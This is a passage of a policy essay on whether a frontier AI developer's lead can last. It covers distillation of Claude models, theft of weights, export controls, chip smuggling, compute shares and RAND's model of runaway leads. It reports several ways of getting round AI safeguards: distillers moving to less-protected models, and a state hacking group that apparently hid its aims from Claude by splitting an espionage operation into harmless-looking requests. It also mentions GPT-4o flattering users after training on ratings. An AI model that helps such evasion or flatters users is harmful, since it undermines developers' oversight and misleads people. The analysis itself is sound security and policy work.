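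The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so distillation can be very fast. K3 was still 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic says that Z.ai targeted American models' hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. Both cases show that a company can train on a leader's outputs and remain months behind, though neither shows how far behind the models would have been without distillation.

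If a leader sells access to AI that can do research, rivals can also use it to speed up their own research without copying anything. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs, according to Anthropic, and the Chinese company SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic restricts how its models' reasoning can move between accounts, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens (the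 small pieces of text that models process) to do this.

If distillers could collect data at only a tenth of their former rate, a collection that used to take three months would take two and a half years. But they may not need as much data as they used to collect, so the reduction in data is a poor measure of how much less rivals learn. One percent of what Alibaba collected would still be 1.5 million exchanges, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

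Distillers can also switch to less protected models. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. When the top two developers are less than a month apart, a follower loses very little time by copying the less protected one. Other companies buy transcripts from resellers that record ordinary users' conversations with Claude. Uren (2026) had argued in July, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, that the United States would not defeat this trade. Anthropic's results are a reason to doubt his pessimism, but they cover only one company's models over a few weeks.

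The American agencies want developers to share intelligence about these campaigns and to make their answers less useful to suspected distillers. Developers could also move suspects to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic reports that its system wrongly flags fewer than one request in 1,000.

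### Theft of research secrets

Research secrets are hard to guard because many employees need them for their work, and the most valuable ones may be short enough to remember. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs large groups of them. Google discovered the copying months after it had ended.

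Rivals in the same country also accuse each other of taking secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and read employees' discussions of their technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

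Even a rival that steals a complete method may save only part of the development time, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. But knowledge of the method, unlike stolen weights, stays useful after the leader releases its next model.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are easier to guard in principle than a research secret. They are very large files that few people need to copy, so a developer can keep them in a few places and limit how much data leaves. But a thief who gets them and has enough chips can skip the leader's entire training run.

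Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 kinds of attack, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking. They defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make a modest effort against many targets;
3. criminal groups and dishonest employees;
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
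5. those agencies' highest-priority operations.

Nevo and colleagues concluded that nobody could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic adopted stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, but its policy did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A model that could decide a contest between great powers would attract such programmes. Unless security has improved a great deal since then, a determined state would probably have a good chance of stealing a leading developer's weights.

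### Does leakage keep the field level?

Leakage has so far kept followers close to the leaders, but it has not made them equal. Google, xAI and Meta recruit from the same pool of engineers as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet in September 2026 they were about as far behind those two as Moonshot was. Leakage also explains only part of the closeness, because developers that buy similar chips and read the same research would make some of the same discoveries without it.

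A leader can weaken several channels at once by keeping its best models internal. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it had not released to the general public. If a developer uses a model privately for h months before release, and a follower then takes m months to distil it, the follower's copy arrives

h + m

months after the leader began to use the original. The 37 days between Fable 5 and K3 suggest that m can be a little over a month. With immediate release and capability doubling every month, the leader would be about 2.3 times as capable as the follower when the copy arrived. After six months of private use, it would be nearly 150 times as capable. Both figures assume that the copy is perfect and that the follower makes no faster progress by itself. A leader that never released the model would close this channel entirely, but it would also give up the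 income.

Departing staff would probably carry less to rivals if AI did most of the research. SignalFire's figures imply that about 3% to 5% of employees leave in any three months. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would lose 28 to 49 during a three-month takeoff, but one with 20 would probably lose one at most. Those who left might also know less, because they would not have done the work themselves.

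A laboratory staffed mainly by AI agents would have to worry less about resignations and bribery, and more about outsiders deceiving its agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for spying in September 2025. A commentator in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) thought the hackers had hidden their purpose from Claude by breaking the operation into small, harmless-looking requests.

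The same case shows how AI can strengthen spying. The group attacked several technology firms and government agencies, and people did as little as 10% to 20% of the work. A state short of skilled hackers could therefore attack many more targets at once. The leader would have better AI for finding and fixing weaknesses in its own systems, and its advantage would grow if it kept its best model to itself. But better software can't remove every risk, because the leader has to stop every attempt, and a spy may bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

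Suppose a rival state has a 5% chance each month of stealing the leader's weights. Its chance of succeeding at least once in six months would be 26%. If the leader's AI cut the monthly chance to 1%, the six-month chance would fall to 6%, but if three rival states each tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 17%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how strong security can still leave a substantial risk when several capable states are trying.

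The value of a stolen model also depends on when it is stolen, because it will soon be outdated unless it can help the thief build the next one. A leader might therefore keep its models secret for years and still lose its lead if a single theft succeeded just after it had automated its research.

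## Can control of computing hardware make a lead last?

A rival that steals the leader's best model still needs chips to run it, so control of hardware can keep a leader ahead even after its ideas and models leak. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, but its lead in models is only a few months. People disagree about whether tighter export controls would lengthen that lead.

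### Why hardware is harder to copy

Ideas and models can spread as documents and files, but every chip has to be manufactured. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train in a reasonable time and how many experiments it can run. Once AI systems do the research, compute also limits how many of them can run at once.

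The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, it grows by only about a third in three months. A three-month takeoff would therefore end before a follower could build much new hardware, and how much each side could do would depend largely on its share of computing power at the start. If takeoff lasted several years, followers would have time to build more hardware.

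### A stolen model with one fifth of the compute

Suppose a leader has the computing power of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and a follower has 200,000. The follower steals the leader's newest model. Each uses half its hardware to run copies of the model as AI researchers, with one H100 per copy, and the other half for experiments and training.

| | Leader | Follower |
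|---|---|---|
| Ability of one copy | same | same |
| Copies running at once | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Experiments of a given size per month | 100 | 20 |
| Time to train a given successor | 3 months | 15 months |

The leader keeps its advantage in work where more copies of an AI get more done, such as running much of an economy or testing thousands of research ideas. But the follower can match the leader at any task that needs only a modest number of copies. If 1,000 copies are enough to find a way into an enemy's communications network, both sides can do it.

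The leader will also improve the model faster. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, the follower works at

(1/5)^a

of the leader's speed. That is 20% if a is 1, and 45% if a is 0.5, which would mean that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month. Six months after the theft, the leader is 28 times as capable as the follower if a is 1, and ten times as capable if a is 0.5. The follower then needs another 24 months or another seven months, respectively, to reach the level the leader has already reached. Nobody knows the right value of a for a laboratory of AI researchers, so the theft could be worth a lot or very little.

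The follower can also put a larger share of its hardware into research. If the leader has five times as much compute but uses four fifths of it to serve paying customers, a follower that serves nobody has the same amount available for research. A government in a hurry could order the follower to do this, although the follower would then have no income from its model.

### Who has the compute?

In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of AI chips) and China had 15%, according to Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates count different things, so they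 don't establish that China's share fell.

If the stock of hardware triples every year, a country with R times as much as another is ahead by

12 × log R / log 3

months of growth. A ratio of 72 to 10 comes to about 22 months, yet the best Chinese models trail by only four to seven months on most measures. Chinese developers get closer than their country's hardware would suggest. Renting chips abroad, distillation and shared research probably all help them, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

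A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute available, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | probably just under 2 million |
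| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's frontier AI group | roughly 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

All of China had about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI, and many companies had to share them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Ownership of AI computing hardware is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so they depend on companies that are sometimes their competitors. But renting lets a developer expand faster than it could by building its own data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equivalent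 to about 300,000 H100 chips.

Among American companies, more compute has not guaranteed a better model. OpenAI had up to 1.7 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and nine months later their best models were less than a month apart. A much larger imbalance might matter more. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together had 20% of the world's compute and kept expanding a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years.

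### What the United States restricts

American export controls cover chips and the tools for making them. Since October 2022, the United States has required export licences for the most powerful AI chips. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the government has denied those licences for China by default, except in approved cases.

The restrictions on tools limit what China can make for itself. China cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Epoch AI expects China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. China also struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

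Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. After the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden-era rule, many in the industry were unsure whether the licence requirement still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the controls, confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force.

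In January 2026, however, the US government had loosened its rules on exporting some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.

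CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would more than double China's stock. But the cap would probably prevent sales on that scale, because Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers, and it sold only 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025.

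### Smuggling

Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as xAI had, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The analysts combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that had left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these came from one case, in which prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The analysts then adjusted the total for undetected cases. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one probably sold. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light could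 be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap in the trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often get the same computing power legally by renting it. The controls covered shipments of chips, and BIS had advised that selling computing time to a customer was not an export. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models in South-East Asian data centres.

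*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the higher figure being an upper bound. Even the lower figure would add about a third to the hardware inside China, so China's 10% share understates what its developers can use.

The new rule took effect on November 19. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed. It also requires licences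 for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies.

Companies could still evade the rule. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, but the same chips can train language models. A company might also spread its work across many small, unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could work for serving customers or running separate experiments.

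A court might also strike the rule down. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Huawei's chips provide the clearest evidence. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei had to rely more on Chinese suppliers. It made the dies about 40% smaller, probably to reduce the number lost to defects, and gave one version only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. A company with unrestricted access to foreign suppliers would have had little reason to accept those limits.

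Prices also suggest that the controls matter. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently think the alternatives are worse.

It is harder to show that the controls have delayed Chinese models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. But Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, and slow data labelling contributed to the delay. Chinese executives often say that a shortage of compute holds them back, though they have a commercial interest in getting American chips. The measured lag between Chinese and American models has shown no clear upward trend since the controls began, but nobody can observe whether it would have been shorter without them.

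### The case against relying on controls

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei's output is expected to grow from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* finds that a system of 384 Ascend chips delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent.

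Linking chips does not create more of them, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. About a third of Huawei's chips that year will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China has other chipmakers, but they would have to grow enormously to change the balance.

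DeepSeek's move towards Huawei is also incomplete. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, previewed in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model on these chips is easier than training one on them. American officials and press reports say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Another objection is that a shortage of chips makes developers more efficient. Stanford HAI describes an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 that performs about as well on several benchmarks. But an efficient method helps the leader too once it becomes public. If both sides need only a fifth as much compute for a given task, the leader's capacity is still the same multiple of the follower's. Efficiency helps the follower most when a fixed level of ability is enough,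 because the follower can then reach that level with the chips it has.

China's strongest long-term advantage may be electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with roughly 50 in the United States, though much of China's new capacity was solar. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American developers run short of power.

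For now, China is limited more by chips than by electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's chips and other computing equipment use 170 megawatts, and that they need about twice as much electricity per unit of computing power as OpenAI's data centres. Even at that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only about two gigawatts. Spare power will help China much more if it learns to make advanced chips in large numbers, so a takeoff in the 2030s could begin with a very different balance from one in 2027.

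### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States stops smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, the loopholes remain and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that the longer lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI, and that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety work.

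Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because the policies it recommends would weaken cheaper competitors and stop them from copying its models. That does not make the argument wrong, but the paper gives no calculation for the 12-to-24-month figure. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of unfounded confidence and ignoring contrary evidence.

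The hardware estimates alone don't justify expecting a lead of 12 months or more. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with 11 times as much compute as China. Raising the ratio from 7 to 11 would lengthen China's hardware lag from about 22 months to 26. If its lag in models grew in proportion, that lag would rise from 4–7 months to roughly 5–8.5. To reach 12 months, the United States would also have to cut off much of the help Chinese developers get from distillation and rented chips.

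Anthropic's better argument is that a hardware advantage could compound once AI does AI research, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. In the stolen-model example, two developers start with equal models, but the one with five times as much compute for research is far ahead within six months. That result depends on the fivefold advantage, which American companies that use most of their chips to serve customers may not have.

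Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and the rental rule followed in November. These restrictions will partly test whether loopholes explain how Chinese developers stayed close. If so, their lag should grow noticeably during 2027. If it stays at four to seven months even though the restrictions work, Chinese developers' own research probably matters more than Anthropic thinks.

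## Do revenue, data and talent entrench a leader?

A developer that earns more can buy more computing hardware and build better models to sell. A leader can also train on data from its users and attract researchers who want to work with the best systems. So far, none of these advantages has entrenched a leader. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's, but by September 2026 the two seem to have been about level. A model by Tobias Sytsma of RAND shows how a small lead could still grow until nobody can catch up, though most of the model's extreme outcomes follow from assuming that AI research is self-reinforcing.

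### Revenue that buys compute

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because American securities rules require an auditor to check only the full-year figures of a company going public.

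Anthropic's revenue has started to cover its compute costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in roughly 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in about two dollars for every dollar spent, with $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in compute costs. That left $6 billion for everything else, including more compute.

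But investors still pay for much of the expansion. Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, yet Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had also committed about $895 billion, or 11 years of revenue at October's rate, to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. The share sale and a private placement alongside it raised $107 billion, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

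Those commitments could hurt Anthropic if sales disappoint. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts, of which the company can't cancel 70%.

Investors are also funding followers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta was seeking up to $95 billion by the time Anthropic published its accounts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Both xAI and Meta trailed the leaders, so a developer can evidently raise huge sums without being first.

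Some of the leader's profits would also go to its competitors. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. If Anthropic pulled far ahead, Google's stake would gain value, and Google could sell some of it to fund its own research.

### Customers who can switch

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so comparing it with Anthropic means using run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. The run rates below are all unaudited. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put Anthropic's at $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's finance chief said OpenAI's had passed $20 billion. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's was about $71 billion. An Axios report that month, based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion.

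The comparison is rough. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that subtract their partners' share first. Even so, a company with less than half the leader's revenue seems to have caught up in nine months. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that revenue entrenches the company with the most, although both companies may be entrenching themselves against smaller rivals.

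Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so they can switch to a competitor quickly. Five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and Anthropic warned investors that large customers could cut their spending or leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic still needs to become so embedded in its customers' operations that switching is almost impossible.

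The slower growth in the third quarter may be a sign that customers were switching providers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI because people disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. And 47% growth in three months is slow only compared with the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

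There is some evidence that Anthropic's customers stay. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with the company in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion more in October. Big customers may also be slow to leave once they have built software around Claude, but they haven't used it long enough to show whether they would stay with a worse model.

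### Data from users

The code editor Cursor is one of the clearest examples of a product that improves through use. It has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and in September 2025 the company said it was training that model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor was handling more than 400 million requests a day, a volume that a new competitor could not have matched.

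User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company thought the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Having the most users has not kept OpenAI ahead. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic's best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. One reason may be that developers now train models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require users. Another may be that the most valuable users often don't share their data. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 to let it train on their conversations, it exempted its business customers, who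 bring in most of its revenue.

### Researchers who follow success

A successful company can offer researchers more money, more compute and better models to work with. Anthropic said it would use some of the money from its share sale to hire and keep skilled staff. Yet researchers do not always go to the company that is ahead. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, when OpenAI was a much larger business.

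A company's success can even make it easier for its employees to leave. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and most holders will be able to sell the rest within 180 days. Employees who become rich have less financial reason to stay, and investors will readily fund well-known researchers who start their own companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, before it had released a product. But Meta's hiring suggests that money alone may not be enough to build a team that works well together.

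### RAND's model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), Sytsma asks when loops like these would make a lead permanent. He models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (Δx, how good their AI systems are), deployment (Δz, how widely their economies use AI) and hardware (Δh). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader-to-follower ratio, so zero means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

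Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts from three months to two years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ means that the follower closes the gap through imitation and investment, and at −0.14 the gap halves about every five years. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which the technology gap grows faster as it gets larger.

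The model represents the data loop with β, the rate at which wider use improves the technology. Better technology also widens use, at rate ρ. If the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, a hardware shortage slows deployment at rate τ, and only the use that the hardware can support improves the technology. The model represents the revenue loop with μ, the rate at which the income gap, Δy, turns into more hardware. It has no separate term for talent.

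The income gap itself is

Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz),

where Δκ is the gap in capital per worker and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. When hardware limits deployment, Δh takes the place of Δz. If investment adjusts at once, Δκ rises to match productivity and the income gap is simply Δx + Δz. If investment adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. With plentiful hardware, this delay never turns a growing lead into a shrinking one.

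### When a lead grows by itself

After the head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on technology and deployment alone. Without an intelligence explosion, the lead grows if

βρ > λxλz.

The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. The right side measures how quickly the two gaps would close without that reinforcement. If λx and λz both equal λ, the gaps eventually grow at a rate of √(βρ) − λ a year, or shrink if that rate is negative.

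Sytsma's "scaling wall" and "development flywheel" scenarios fall on opposite sides of the condition. The table works them out with plentiful hardware.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Yearly rate | −0.18 | +0.70 |
| Result | gaps halve in about 3.9 years | gaps double in about 1 year |

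Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. If the leader in the flywheel scenario starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, its technology will be 21% ahead after one year, more than twice as good after three and over 20 times as good after five.

It would run short of hardware well before then, because its deployment gap grows much faster than its hardware gap. Sytsma derives a different condition for this situation. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead still grows when

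βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In the flywheel scenario, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead keeps growing, but the gaps now take about four and a half years to double instead of one year. In the scaling-wall scenario, the left side is 0.0005 and the right side is 0.06, so the lead shrinks.

A hardware shortage can therefore protect a leader as well as slow it down. Because the leader earns more than a follower, it can buy more of the scarce hardware, which lets it use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more.

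### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how many runs converged, meaning the gaps tended to close, and how many gave the leader at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. A leader starting from equal income would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year to reach that ratio.

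| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes the chance that a lead will grow, but it makes a very large gap more likely. In runs that neither converged nor reached a hundredfold gap, the leader's final income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's, so saying that about 80% of runs diverge exaggerates the results.

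Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the feedback loop between use and learning drove it in just two. In a shorter essay on the results, Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

He also tested whether a follower could stop the process once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A strong version of what he calls full-stack denial, which restricts the leader's access to chips, supplies and infrastructure, averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of cases without one. Limiting the spread of the leader's AI in other countries averted it in only 0.8% and 19.3% of cases, respectively.

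The results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs. Denial's poor result with an intelligence explosion depends on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy could be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a bloc with a λx of 0.3 would still have 0.24, and its lead would keep growing. A policy that could stop the leader's AI research altogether would do better, if one exists.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the intelligence-explosion runs, in which strong denial averted about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because weak denial at a fivefold gap averted only 30%, compared with 92.8% for strong denial, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference.

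### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs. Since he always made λz negative, any positive λx meets the condition for a growing lead, even if use produces no useful data. Most runs therefore assumed an intelligence explosion, and all of those were bound to diverge.

The result depends heavily on the guess about λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10% chance and changed nothing else would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of half the time.

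The upper limit of 0.50 is also largely a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses four. He then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed becomes a lasting gap between the blocs. The calculation applies only if the leader alone has automated AI research, but two developers could do so within weeks of each other.

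It also treats two different quantities as the same. The calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, while λx is the gap's growth rate relative to its current size. The two match only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. For a leader 10% ahead, a λx of 0.50 adds about a tenth as much to the gap each year as the calculation implies, and it adds more than the calculation implies once the lead exceeds about 2.7 times.

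Even less evidence supports the values of β and ρ. Sytsma drew both from between 0 and 1 and says the effects they describe have no empirical precedent. Cursor's results suggest β is above zero for at least one product, but they don't show how much AI in general improves with use.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes AI can replace human workers in every task. He shows that if people remain important to production, extra AI raises income less, so a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in income. He also keeps the strength of each effect constant as the gaps grow. If followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a lead that would otherwise grow forever would level off, though perhaps at a very high ratio of leader to follower.

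In the model, the two blocs do not trade goods or AI services, no third country can help the follower, and AI systems always do what their operators intend. The model also has no random breakthroughs or failures, so the follower can close the gap but never overtake the leader.

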